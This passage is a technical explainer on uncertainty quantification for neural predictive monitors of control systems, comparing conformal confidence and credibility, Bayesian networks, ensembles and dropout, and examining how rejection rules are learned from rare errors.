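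The ranking can change if there are more than two classes, because confidence then depends on the most probable other label as well as the chosen one. In a problem with nine classes, for example, the network might give its chosen label a probability of 0.60 on two different inputs. On the first, one other label gets the remaining 0.40. On the second, the eight other labels get 0.05 each. With the nine calibration scores above, both predictions have a credibility of 0.3, but the confidence is 0.8 for the first and 0.9 for the second. A monitor that only chooses between "safe" and "unsafe" doesn't benefit from this, because it has only two classes.

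Per-class p-values, usually called label-conditional p-values, also change the ranking. They compare a possible label only with calibration examples that truly have that label. With ties counted in full, the formula is

p_y = (#{i : y_i = y and α_i ≥ α_y} + 1) / (n_y + 1),

where n_y is the number of calibration examples with label y. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this as carrying out conformal prediction separately within each class.

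The main reason to use per-class p-values is that the ordinary guarantee can hold even when the error rate in a rare class is high. If 2% of states are dangerous, regions could leave out "unsafe" for all of them and still contain the true label 98% of the time. The spam filter had a milder form of this problem. At ε = 5%, the ordinary regions left out the true label for 3.64% of legitimate emails and 9.06% of spam, averaged over the eight runs. With per-class p-values, the figures were 5.10% and 5.15%.

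The p-value of "unsafe" matters most for a safety monitor. If the monitor accepts the answer "safe" only when that p-value is at most ε, it will accept "safe" for at most a share ε of dangerous states on average. This limits missed violations, but only as an average over all dangerous states. The calibration set needs enough dangerous states, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n_y + 1), where n_y is the number of them in the set. Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100 examples.

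However, per-class p-values add little information about individual predictions. A "safe" and an "unsafe" answer with the same softmax probability can now have different confidence and credibility, but within each answer the p-values still follow the network's output. This is much like setting a separate softmax threshold for each answer. Vovk proved that the pairs of per-class p-values lie close to the ROC curve, which shows how a classifier's two error rates change as its threshold moves, so a single number, the position along the curve, approximately determines both p-values. The label with the larger p-value can also differ from the network's own answer, so engineers have to decide which one the monitor should report.

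A score adds new information about a prediction only if it uses something other than the two class probabilities. Gammerman and Vovk describe a nearest-neighbor score, which divides the total distance from an example to its k nearest neighbors with the same label by the total distance to its k nearest neighbors with a different label. A pendulum state with the tentative label "safe" would have a high score if the labelled states around it were mostly unsafe, even if the network gave "safe" a probability near 1. Such a score could catch some errors that the softmax probabilities don't reveal, but it would require searching the stored examples for each prediction, and distances can be less informative in systems with many variables.

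Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016) point out in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* that p-values depend only on how the score orders the examples, so a new score that keeps the same order changes nothing. Replacing 1 − f_y with −log f_y, for instance, would leave every p-value unchanged. In the 2019 chapter, Bortolussi and colleagues report that they tried other scores designed for neural networks and found no significant differences, as one would expect if those scores also rise as the probability of the label falls.

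### Why credibility is unstable

An accurate network gives the true label a probability close to 1 on most calibration examples, so most calibration scores are close to 0. The score of the label chosen for a new state is usually also close to 0. The label's p-value then depends on exactly where that score ranks among many calibration scores that are almost equal to it.

Suppose that 90% of the calibration scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.001 and the rest are higher. If the network gives its answer a probability of 0.9999, the score is 0.0001 and the credibility is about 0.91. If the probability is 0.9991, the score is 0.0009 and the credibility is about 0.19. Both probabilities are close to 1, and the difference between them may be unrelated to whether the answer is right.

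Confidence hardly changes over the same range because it depends on the number of calibration scores above 0.9999 or 0.9991, and only very confident mistakes score that high. In the 2019 chapter, confidence stayed in a very narrow band near 100%, while credibility fell sharply even in regions where the network classified states correctly. Bortolussi and colleagues expect confidence to become more sensitive and credibility less sensitive when the network is less accurate.

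Two networks trained on the same data can agree on nearly every label and still differ by a few ten-thousandths in their probabilities. In *Neural Predictive Monitoring*, Bortolussi and colleagues compare two such networks for the spiking neuron. Both had low credibility in the regions where they made errors, but elsewhere their credibility values differed widely. A credibility threshold that suits one network may therefore reject many correct predictions from another.

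To fix this, they add examples with higher scores to the calibration set. They sample many new states, keep those that the current rule rejects, and have the oracle label them. With more calibration scores away from 0, a small change in the network's output moves its score past fewer of them, and the regions of low credibility shrink towards the places where errors actually occur. But the enlarged calibration set contains a higher share of difficult states than the system will meet in operation, so the examples met in operation are no longer exchangeable with the calibration examples, and the original guarantee no longer applies as stated.

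## Computing Bayesian variance and other uncertainty measures

Differences between networks trained on the same data make credibility unstable, but they can also be useful. If many networks fit the training data equally well but disagree about a new state, the data probably contain little information about that state.

A Bayesian neural network can measure this disagreement. *Bayesian neural predictive monitoring* (2020) introduced it as an alternative to confidence and credibility, and Bortolussi and colleagues later tested both versions of the monitor on the same systems.

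### A distribution over networks

Ordinary training produces a single value for each weight, an adjustable number in the network. A Bayesian neural network instead has a probability distribution over the weights. One complete list of weight values, w, defines one network, and the distribution describes how plausible each network is. The pendulum network has three hidden layers of 10 neurons each, so w contains roughly 260 values.

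Before training, this distribution is the prior, p(w). Bortolussi and colleagues used a standard normal distribution for the weights, which makes values near 0 the most plausible and values beyond 3 or −3 very unlikely. The labelled training states Z turn the prior into the posterior through Bayes' rule:

p(w | Z) = p(Z | w) · p(w) / p(Z)

Here p(Z | w) is the product of the probabilities that network w gives to the true labels. Suppose two networks differ on only one training state, where the first gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. The data then multiply the prior odds of the first network relative to the second by nine.

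To classify a new state x, the method averages the predictions of all possible networks, weighted by the posterior. No formula gives this average exactly, so engineers draw N networks from the posterior and use

m = (1/N) · [f₁(x) + … + f_N(x)],

where f_i(x) is the probability of "unsafe" from the i-th network. Bortolussi and colleagues drew 100 networks. The monitor outputs "unsafe" if m is above 0.5.

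The average replaces the single network as the predictor, so switching from conformal to Bayesian uncertainty also changes which predictions are wrong. A fair comparison has to account for both the number of errors and how well the rule detects them.

### Two ways to approximate the posterior

Drawing networks from the posterior is difficult, and Bortolussi and colleagues tried two approximate methods.

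Hamiltonian Monte Carlo simulates a ball rolling over a landscape in which more plausible networks lie lower. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, follows its motion for a while and records where it ends up. A check at the end of each move sometimes returns the ball to where that move began, which corrects for inaccuracies in the simulation. Over a long enough run, the recorded positions follow the posterior.

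This method assumes nothing about the posterior's shape, but a real run is finite. Engineers have to choose the size of the simulation steps, the length of each move and the number of moves. If the steps are too large, the check undoes most moves. If the moves are too short, the ball explores only a small area, so the recorded networks are too similar and the variance computed from them is too low. This error can be hard to notice.

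Performance on the water tanks depended heavily on tuning. With suitable settings, the Hamiltonian version had an error rate of 2.5%, and its rule detected 96.8% of the errors. When Bortolussi and colleagues added randomly sampled states to the data and retrained with the old settings, the error rate rose to 8.1% and the detection rate fell to 52.6%. After retuning, the rates were 1.4% and 96.5%. Engineers who retrain such a monitor need to repeat the tuning and testing each time.

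Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w), usually a normal distribution, and adjusts its mean and variance to bring it as close to the posterior as possible. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The posterior itself is unknown, so the algorithm maximizes an equivalent quantity:

average of log p(Z | w) over q − divergence of q from the prior.

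The first term favors networks that fit the labels, and the second keeps q close to the prior. Once q is fitted, it is easy to draw networks from it.

The drawback is that the posterior may not have the assumed shape. If quite different sets of weights fit the data well, the posterior has several peaks, and the fitted normal distribution tends to cover only one of them. The sampled networks' predictions then differ less than they should. Variational inference also needs tuning, and Bortolussi and colleagues note that the best settings may differ between systems.

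Both methods take longer at run time than a single network, because the monitor has to run every sampled network on each state. For the artificial pancreas, one prediction and its accept-or-reject decision took about 15 milliseconds with variational inference and 8 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, compared with 2 for the conformal version.

### What the variance adds

The uncertainty measure u(x) consists of the mean m and a variance. Bortolussi and colleagues define the variance as that of the "predictive distribution", which is ambiguous. It could mean the variance of the label, which is 1 with probability m and 0 otherwise, but that variance is m(1 − m) and is already determined by the mean. It could also mean the variance of the probabilities f across the sampled networks, which does add information.

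The two variances are related by

m(1 − m) = average of f(1 − f) + variance of f.

This holds because the average of f(1 − f) is m minus the average of f², and the variance of f is the average of f² minus m². Adding the two cancels the average of f² and leaves m − m².

Three sets of five networks show the difference:

| Outputs of the five networks | Mean m | m(1 − m) | Average of f(1 − f) | Variance of f |
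|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The first two sets have the same mean, but only in the second do the networks disagree.

Researchers often call the average of f(1 − f) aleatoric uncertainty, meaning randomness in the outcome itself, and the variance of f epistemic uncertainty, meaning a lack of knowledge. These names don't fit the pendulum well, because it is deterministic. If every network outputs 0.5 for a state near the boundary, that is because none of them has learned precisely where the boundary is.

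The variance is less obviously useful for deciding which predictions to reject. If m were the correct probability of danger, the prediction "unsafe" would have a 10% chance of being wrong in both of the first two rows, so Chow's rule would treat them alike and the variance would be irrelevant. The variance helps only if m is inaccurate and, among predictions with the same m, those with a higher variance are wrong more often. Labelled validation data can show whether this is true, and the Bayesian monitor learns its rule from such data with a Gaussian process classifier.

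The variance can also take only a narrow range of values when the mean m is close to 0 or 1, because it cannot exceed m(1 − m). At m = 0.99, its maximum is 0.0099.

The third row shows why the variance is not enough on its own. The networks all give the same output, but the prediction is no better than chance. Yildirim, Ozer and Davulcu (2019), in *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification*, therefore accept a prediction only if the mean is far enough from 0.5 and the standard deviation is low enough, with separate limits for each class.

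### When low variance is misleading

A variance carries no guarantee by itself, unlike a conformal p-value. Engineers have to check labelled examples to find out how often predictions with a variance of 0.04 are wrong.

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compares two methods for networks that predict quantities instead of classes. An ensemble of ten networks predicted more accurately than a single network with dropout, a sampling method that needs less computation. But the ensemble's uncertainty ranges were too narrow by more than a factor of two, judged by how often they contained the true value. The dropout ranges did not have this problem.

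The prior matters most where data are scarce. All plausible networks must fit roughly the same labels near the training states, but farther away, the prior and the network's design largely determine how much the networks differ. Bortolussi and colleagues expect high variance in regions without data, but this depends on whether the prior and the approximation allow the networks to differ enough there.

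Networks can also make the same mistake. Suppose a small pocket of dangerous states lies among safe ones, and the training set contains no states from the pocket. Networks that fit the surrounding states may all output a probability of danger near 0.01 inside it. The mean and variance are then both close to 0, so the rule will probably accept these missed violations. Drawing more networks from the same posterior would not help.

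A small sample can also miss disagreement. If 1% of the plausible networks would output "unsafe" for a state, a sample of 100 independently drawn networks would include none of them about 37% of the time.

### Cheaper measures

The simplest alternatives need only one run of one network. They are the largest softmax probability, the margin between the two largest probabilities, and the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. With two classes, all three rank predictions in the same order, as do confidence and credibility. With more classes, the rankings can differ, but often only slightly. For the ten-class image classifier in *ShiftGuard* (2026), the rank correlation between the largest probability and the entropy rounded to 1.000.

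Rounding can spoil these scores. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so softmax probabilities very close to 1 can round to exactly 1 and lose their order. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found that with standard 32-bit numbers, rounding affected 82% of one classifier's predictions on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. A randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 86% of the time with 32-bit numbers and 95% of the time with 64-bit numbers. A safety monitor with an accuracy above 99% could have the same problem, which its engineers can avoid by using higher precision or by ranking predictions by the raw scores from before the softmax step.

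Dropout sampling gets several predictions from one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of neurons at each training step. In dropout sampling, engineers also apply dropout in operation, run the network perhaps 50 or 100 times on the same input, and compute the mean and variance of the outputs. Under certain assumptions, this approximates a Bayesian neural network. The method needs only one round of training, but engineers must also choose what share of neurons to switch off. Switching off half would leave about five per layer in the pendulum network, which might be too few for accurate predictions.

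An ensemble is a group of networks, often five or ten, that engineers train separately from different random starting weights. They average the networks' outputs and can use the variance as an uncertainty measure, without choosing a prior. Training and running ten networks takes ten times as much computation as one, which is a serious burden for large models but a minor one for networks that train in seconds. An ensemble of ten would need fewer runs per prediction than the Bayesian monitor, which uses 100 sampled networks.

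Another approach is to train a separate error predictor. ConfidNet, for example, extends a classifier and learns to estimate the probability the classifier gives to the true label. It can use the classifier's internal features, so it can assign different scores to two inputs with identical softmax outputs, which the rule G cannot do. But like G, an error predictor has few errors to learn from if the classifier is accurate.

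### Large comparisons on images

Jaeger and colleagues tested these kinds of scores together because researchers had mostly developed and evaluated them separately. They used six image data sets and two types of classifier, and averaged most results over five runs. The test images included ordinary images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes.

The main measure was the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds. The table shows it as errors per 1,000 accepted predictions, for ordinary test images and the smaller type of classifier. "Dropout mean" is the largest class probability after averaging over 50 dropout runs. "Dropout disagreement" is an entropy-based counterpart of the variance.

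| Data set | Softmax | Dropout mean | Dropout disagreement | ConfidNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| iWildCam (wildlife photos) | 62.3 | 52.6 | 53.5 | 143 |
| BREEDS (everyday objects and animals) | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.19 | 8.30 |
| CAMELYON (tissue images) | 10.1 | 6.93 | 7.40 | 5.04 |
| CIFAR-100 (photos, 100 classes) | 70.2 | 67.0 | 76.9 | 72.7 |
| CIFAR-10 (photos, 10 classes) | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.71 | 5.32 |
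| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.91 | 4.81 |

Averaging the dropout runs gave a lower error rate than the plain softmax score on all six data sets. Using only the disagreement between runs did worse than using their average every time, which suggests that the average is more useful. The table does not show whether a rule that uses both would do better still.

The gains from dropout came partly from training a more accurate classifier. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet was better than the dropout mean at telling right from wrong predictions, but fewer errors got through overall with dropout because the classifier made fewer. With the larger type of classifier, dropout raised the figure for iWildCam from 86.1 to 113.

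No method from the literature beat the simple softmax score across the whole range of tests, and it has mostly remained a strong baseline in later work. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites other careful evaluations in which more elaborate scores rarely did better. *ShiftGuard* added a measure of how far each image's internal features lay from familiar examples. This made error detection worse in its single experiment, so new information does not necessarily improve a score.

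Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compared four methods on CIFAR-100 with three network designs. They measured how far each method fell short of a perfect ranking, which would accept every correct prediction before any wrong one. Ensembles of five networks reduced this gap the most. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw class scores by a constant before the softmax, made the probabilities more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged, and it can't change the ranking when there are only two classes.

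Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, ran a broader test of 23 methods, with three runs of each. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, and reported accuracy averaged over all rejection rates. Subtracting their figures from one gives the same unit as above, errors per 1,000 accepted predictions:

| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single network | 73 | 7 |
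| Ensemble of 10 networks | 65 | 3 |
| Bayesian network, 100 samples | 70 | 18 |
| Dropout, 100 runs | 79 | 10 |

The ensemble reduced errors by about a tenth on ImageNet and by more than half on CIFAR-10. The Bayesian network was slightly better than a single network on ImageNet and much worse on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues used a narrow prior centered on the weights of an already trained network. On CIFAR-10, they used a wide prior centered on zero, much like the one in the pendulum monitor. The data and network sizes also differed, so the prior may not be the whole explanation.

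These methods ranked predictions by total uncertainty, so the results mainly show the benefit of averaging. Hofman and colleagues tested epistemic uncertainty separately by checking whether it was higher for images unlike the training data. When networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested with very different images, the Bayesian network ranked an unfamiliar image as more uncertain than a familiar one 83.5% of the time, compared with 91.2% for a single network and 92.8% for the ensemble. This is evidence against assuming that Bayesian variance is high wherever data are missing.

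It is uncertain how well these results apply to a safety monitor. The benchmarks use large image classifiers with many classes, and their averages include rejection rates of 50% or 90%, which are too high for most monitors. For a small two-class network, I expect an ensemble to be the most sensible alternative to test first, since it takes little compute at that size and requires no prior.

### Label smoothing makes rejection worse

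How engineers train a network can matter as much as the score they compute from it. Label smoothing, a common technique for improving accuracy, replaces the usual training targets, 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, with slightly less extreme ones. With two classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05.

Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained networks that differed only in the amount of label smoothing. They tested two designs on ImageNet and one on Cityscapes, where the network labels each pixel of a street scene. Smoothing sometimes improved accuracy when the system accepted every prediction, but it consistently made rejection less effective, and stronger smoothing did more harm. When they capped the error rate among accepted predictions at 1% on ImageNet, the smoothed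 networks could accept almost none. In one street scene, a smoothed network was highly confident when it mistook part of a sidewalk for road, while the network without smoothing made the same mistake with much more uncertainty.

Hofman and colleagues found the same effect. Smoothing raised the number of errors per 1,000 accepted predictions from 73 to 95 on ImageNet and from 7 to 21 on CIFAR-10.

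Smoothing changes the ranking even though it softens every target by the same amount. Xia and colleagues traced this to how the training updates affect the raw class scores. Smoothing lowers the highest score more when the prediction is likely to be right than when it is likely to be wrong, so correct predictions lose some of their lead over errors.

Dividing the raw scores by their overall size after training largely reversed the damage in these experiments. This would not work for the pendulum network, which has a single output. Dividing one score by its own size leaves only its sign, so every "safe" prediction would look equally certain. Engineers who build such a monitor should train it without label smoothing and, if they start from someone else's network, check how it was trained. Xia and colleagues note that smoothing is so common on ImageNet that papers sometimes don't mention it.

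## Learning the rule from labelled data

An uncertainty measure produces numbers, and engineers still have to decide which values should lead to rejection. Bortolussi and colleagues treat this as a second classification problem, where the rule G learns to tell the predictor's errors from its correct answers. G can be far simpler than the predictor because it takes only one or two numbers as input, but it has very few errors to learn from.

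### Building the training data

Engineers build the data and train the rule in four steps, before the system goes into operation:

1. Run the finished predictor on every state in the validation set.
2. Record the uncertainty values u(x) for each state.
3. Compare each prediction with the oracle's label, and write 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right.
4. Train a small classifier to predict these 1s and 0s from the uncertainty values.

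If the rule should catch only missed violations, they write 1 for those and 0 for everything else, including false alarms. Four made-up states show the difference:

| Prediction | True label | Confidence | Credibility | Label, all errors | Label, missed violations only |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe | Safe | 0.9998 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 0.9975 | 0.03 | 1 | 1 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0.9998 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
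| Unsafe | Safe | 0.9968 | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |

G trains on the confidence and credibility columns and one of the two label columns.

Plotting the data before learning a rule can save effort. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) describes such a check for malware detectors, called an alpha assessment, which plots the p-values of correct and wrong predictions separately for each class. If the two groups overlap heavily, the nonconformity score is a poor choice, and a better rule will not make up for it.

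### Using the calibration states twice

When the calibration states are also used as the validation set, engineers compute both p-values for each state from the scores of the other q − 1 states.

The nine calibration scores from the earlier example show why this is necessary. The only misclassified example has a score of 0.90, because the network gave its wrong answer a probability of 0.90. If that score stays in the set, the example is compared with itself, so the true label's p-value is (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2 and the confidence is 0.8. Without it, the p-value is (0 + 1)/9 = 0.11 and the confidence is 0.89. Leaving the score in would make every error in the calibration set look slightly more uncertain. Training could produce a rule that relies on this difference, but new errors would not have it.

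Removing the score solves that problem, but each state's values still depend on all the other states. Suppose engineers hold back a fifth of the states to check the rule. The scores of those states have already influenced the values the rule trained on, so the check is independent only if the engineers recompute the p-values without those scores.

A threshold on confidence also cannot reject the most confident mistake in these data without rejecting every correct prediction that is even more confident. Once the mistake's own score is removed, no remaining score is as high, so its confidence takes the largest possible value, the same as theirs. The rule therefore has to rely on credibility to catch such an error. In the early tests where the group chose a threshold by eye, at least 95% of predictions were more confident than every calibration mistake.

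### Three published rules

**Separate thresholds.** Bortolussi and colleagues (2019) used linear support vector classifiers, which place a boundary between two groups of examples, with a wide margin on either side where possible. When the input is a single number, the boundary is a threshold.

Bortolussi and colleagues trained four of these classifiers. For missed violations, one classifier learned a threshold on confidence and another learned a threshold on credibility. The other two did the same for false alarms. The final rule uses the higher threshold for each measure and rejects a prediction that falls below either one. For example, if the confidence thresholds are 0.9970 and 0.9962 and the credibility thresholds are 0.05 and 0.08, the rule rejects any prediction with a confidence below 0.9970 or a credibility below 0.08. They preferred this to a weighted sum of the two measures because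 it is easier to interpret.

Both measures rise with m, the probability the network assigns to its answer, so each of the four thresholds corresponds to a value of m. Apart from random tie-breaking, the combined rule therefore amounts to a single threshold, rejecting a prediction when m is below the highest of those four values.

**A curved boundary.** The 2021 paper replaces the four classifiers with one that reads confidence and credibility together. It uses a radial kernel, which measures how similar two pairs of values are:

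k(u, u′) = exp(−g · ‖u − u′‖²).

The similarity between two pairs is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by g. The classifier computes a weighted sum of the similarities between a new pair and certain training pairs, where training pairs from errors raise the sum and those from correct predictions lower it. It then adds a constant and rejects the prediction if the result is above 0.

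Bortolussi and colleagues report that this kernel did better than linear and polynomial ones, but they give no figures. In *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability* (2021), three of them, Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti, extended the monitor to systems whose state it can observe only partly and with noise. They returned to a simpler rule, a linear classifier on the same two measures, because it worked well when errors were very rare.

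A curved boundary probably doesn't help here. Confidence and credibility both depend on m alone, so the pairs lie along a single curve, from low m to high m. A threshold cuts this curve once, but a radial boundary can cut it several times, accepting some predictions with a low m while rejecting others with a higher one. With only 27 errors, such a gap is more likely to be due to chance than to a real pattern.

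With 27 errors among 6,000 calibration states, confidence varies only between about 0.995 and 1, while credibility covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 1. The distance in the kernel therefore depends almost entirely on credibility unless engineers rescale the two measures first.

The Bayesian version uses a Gaussian process, which takes as inputs the mean and variance of the sampled networks' predictions. These are separate pieces of information, so a boundary in two dimensions makes more sense. The boundary has to be curved or have two parts, because the most uncertain means are near 0.5, with reliable predictions on both sides.

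A Gaussian process classifier gives each pair of values a hidden score and assumes that similar pairs have similar scores. It converts the score into a probability of error. No exact formula exists for this probability, so Bortolussi and colleagues use the Laplace method, which approximates the distribution of the hidden scores with a normal distribution.

Bortolussi and colleagues make two further choices to deal with the shortage of errors. First, they pick the kernel width that gives the highest detection rate. Engineers usually pick the width under which the observed labels are most probable, but this mainly rewards a good fit to the correct predictions. Choosing by detection rate needs care, since a rule that rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%.

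The second choice is the cutoff on the probability of error. A cutoff of 0.5 would reject very little, so they use the value that maximizes

detection rate − needless-rejection rate,

where the needless-rejection rate is the share of correct predictions that the rule rejects.

They make both choices on the same data that trained the classifier. A flexible classifier tends to give training errors higher probabilities than similar new ones, so a cutoff that catches most training errors may be too high for new errors. This could be one reason the pendulum rule with variational inference detected only 84% of errors in the test, although the experiments do not isolate the cause. Engineers could avoid the problem by choosing the cutoff on states that the classifier was not trained on.

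### How the weights set a cutoff

Both support vector versions make up for the rarity of errors by giving the two kinds of mistake different weights. With q validation states, n errors among them and a strictness setting r, the weights are

missed error: rq / (2n)

needless rejection: q / (2r(q − n)).

For the pendulum, q is about 6,000 and n is about 27. With r = 1, a missed error has a weight of 111 and a needless rejection has a weight of 0.502, a ratio of 221. The 27 errors then have a total weight of 3,000, and so do the 5,973 correct predictions.

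These weights imply a cutoff on the probability of error. Take a group of states with the same uncertainty values, and let p be the probability that a prediction in the group is wrong. Accepting one of these predictions costs 111p on average, and rejecting it costs 0.502(1 − p). Rejection is cheaper when

p / (1 − p) > 27 / 5,973,

which is the same as p > 27/6,000, or 0.45%. This is the predictor's overall error rate. With r = 1, the weights therefore tell the rule to reject wherever errors are more common than average.

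The Gaussian process cutoff has the same target. Suppose the rule rejects one more group of states, with a errors and b correct predictions. This raises the detection rate by a/n and the needless-rejection rate by b/(q − n). The difference between the two rates grows only if a/n is larger than b/(q − n), which again means the group's error rate is above the overall error rate n/q.

An invented validation set of 6,000 states shows how strict this is. For each group, the last column gives the difference between the two rates if the rule rejects that group and all those above it.

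| Uncertainty | States | Errors | Error rate | Detection minus needless-rejection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Very high | 50 | 15 | 30% | 0.550 |
| High | 150 | 8 | 5.3% | 0.822 |
| Medium | 400 | 3 | 0.75% | 0.867 |
| Low | 5,400 | 1 | 0.02% | 0 |

Both methods would reject the top three groups, which contain 600 states and 26 of the 27 errors. Rejecting the medium group adds 397 needless rejections and catches only three more errors, about 132 needless rejections per error. If a missed error is only 50 times as bad as a needless rejection, the cutoff should be 1/51, or about 2%, and the rule should accept the medium group.

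Engineers can set the ratio through r, but its effect is easy to underestimate because r appears in both weights. The ratio is r²(q − n)/n, so doubling r to 2 raises it from 221 to 885 and lowers the cutoff to 0.11%. Halving r to 0.5 reduces the ratio to 55 and raises the cutoff to 1.8%. To make a missed error count k times as much as a needless rejection, they should set

r = √(kn / (q − n)).

For k = 50 on the pendulum, r is about 0.48.

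When r stays at 1, each system's ratio depends only on its predictor's error rate. At the error rates in the 2021 tests, the ratio would be about 830 for the cruise controller and 174 for the helicopter.

Bortolussi and colleagues also tried to make the learned rule less strict by applying conformal prediction to the support vector classifier itself, with per-class p-values and a fresh set of labelled examples. The modified rule rejected a prediction only if "error" was the only plausible label. On the artificial pancreas and the helicopter, it matched the original rule's detection rate with fewer rejections at error levels of 5.7% and 3%. The evidence is weak, because they picked those levels after comparing many and had also retrained the predictor in between. If the conformal score follows the distance from the boundary, the method mostly moves the boundary, which engineers could do directly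 by lowering r.

### Too few errors to place the boundary

Even with the right weights, a few errors largely determine where the boundary falls. In the table, the medium group has three errors in 400 states, an observed rate of 0.75%. If its true rate were 0.3%, below the 0.45% cutoff, it would still produce three or more errors about 12% of the time, and the rule would then wrongly reject the whole group. Weighting cannot fix this, because it makes each error count for more without adding information.

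The best remedy is to find more errors. Labelling 1,000 random pendulum states would find only about four or five. Errors are much more common among the states that the current rule rejects. In the pendulum test, 45 of the 537 rejected predictions were wrong, or about 84 per 1,000. Bortolussi and colleagues label such states with the oracle to retrain both the predictor and the rule.

Engineers can also use the method to improve the rule for a predictor they have already finished. However, the enlarged validation set contains far more errors than will occur in operation, so n/q is no longer the real error rate and the standard weights will produce a different cutoff. Engineers can correct this by giving the extra states a lower weight, so that each region counts as much as it does in a random sample. The method also finds no errors among the predictions that the current rule accepts, so engineers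 still need some random states to look for those.

### The claim that the rule is optimal

In the 2019 paper, Bortolussi and colleagues state as a proposition that their thresholds are the "best approximate solutions" to the problem of finding an ideal rule, meaning that the thresholds minimize the probability of wrongly accepting or rejecting a prediction. In a proof sketch, they argue that a support vector classifier separates errors from correct predictions optimally on the calibration set, and that the result also holds for any new state because the procedure leaves out each state's own score.

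The first step fails because a support vector classifier doesn't minimize the number of wrong verdicts. Its penalty for an example on the wrong side grows with the distance from the boundary, as stated in the proof sketch. Suppose the margin is 0.1 wide on each side of a credibility threshold, and accepted errors and needless rejections have the same weight. An accepted error 0.75 beyond the threshold then has a penalty of 1 + 0.75/0.1 = 8.5, while a needless rejection just inside the threshold has a penalty of about 1. Training therefore favours eight such rejections over one such error, because their total penalty is lower.

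The weights create a second problem. The ideal rule in the proposition counts both kinds of mistake equally, but training counts a missed error hundreds of times as much as the other kind, so it optimizes a different objective.

The best thresholds on the calibration set may not be the best ones for new states. Suppose a threshold is just strict enough to catch all n errors in the set. The next error is equally likely to have any uncertainty rank among the n + 1 errors, so there is a 1 in n + 1 chance that it is less uncertain than all the others and the rule misses it. That chance is 3.6% with 27 errors and 7.7% with 12 missed violations, roughly the number expected for the artificial pancreas. Leaving out each state's own score makes the p-values fair, but the same states still determine the thresholds.

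Two thresholds that are each best on their own may not be best together. If both catch the same errors, joining them with "or" rejects all the correct outputs that either would reject, without catching any more errors. The 2021 paper drops the proposition and describes the learned rule as a "(sub-)optimal" solution.

For a single measure, engineers can find the truly best threshold on the validation set without a support vector classifier. They sort the states by uncertainty and try every possible threshold, which takes only 6,001 trials for 6,000 states. For each one they compute

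k × missed errors + needless rejections

and keep the threshold with the lowest total. With k = 50, rejecting the top two groups in the table gives 50 × 4 + 177 = 377. Rejecting only the top group gives 635, and rejecting the top three gives 624. The result still depends on the luck of the sample, but the goal is explicit and the calculation is easy to check.

### Other simple rules

A single threshold is already common. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022), for example, uses credibility alone to decide whether to reject and calls this common practice. Barbero and colleagues use a separate threshold for each predicted class, which suits malware detection because p-values can differ between malicious and harmless apps. In a safety monitor, this would mean one threshold for "safe" outputs and another for "unsafe" ones, which would split the errors into two smaller groups.

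In *SENA*, Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues set a threshold for each class from distances between activations, the values in the network's second-to-last layer. For each class, their monitor stores representative activations from correctly classified training images, then measures how far these lie from one another and from the activations of misclassified images. The threshold is the mean plus one standard deviation of the distances in the range where the two groups overlap. If a class has no errors in training, the threshold is the largest distance between correct examples.

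SENA learns its threshold for "cat" from cats that the network misclassified as something else. But it applies that threshold when the network outputs "cat", so the errors it has to catch are other things misclassified as cats. This mismatch is easy to miss when building such a data set. A rule for "safe" outputs should learn from wrong "safe" outputs, which are dangerous states that the predictor classified as safe.

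Yildirim and colleagues' rule uses the mean and standard deviation of several predictions. They fit all four thresholds, two for each class, at once. They use mixed-integer programming, an optimization method that can handle yes-or-no decisions, which lets them count accepted errors directly instead of penalizing distance.

The method barely penalizes rejections. Each accepted error adds a penalty of 1, while rejecting every example would add a total penalty equal to the classifier's overall error rate, which is less than 1. The method will therefore reject any number of examples to avoid one more error, up to a fixed cap of 10% to 25%. Engineers building a safety monitor would need to set a realistic penalty for rejections instead.

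Yildirim and colleagues compared the four thresholds with ranking by standard deviation alone and by mean alone. They used ten small data sets of 208 to 2,584 examples and repeated each test 32 times. The four thresholds, which combine both measures, were nearly always best, and the standard deviation came second. The mean alone did about as well as random rejection, which is surprising because it was more useful than the standard deviation in the image tests by Jaeger and colleagues. The value of combining the two measures probably depends heavily on the data and the network.

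Even four thresholds can be too many for a small data set. On a data set of 435 examples, the combined rule accepted no wrong predictions in training, but on new examples the predictions it accepted were less accurate than those accepted using the standard deviation alone. Yildirim and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

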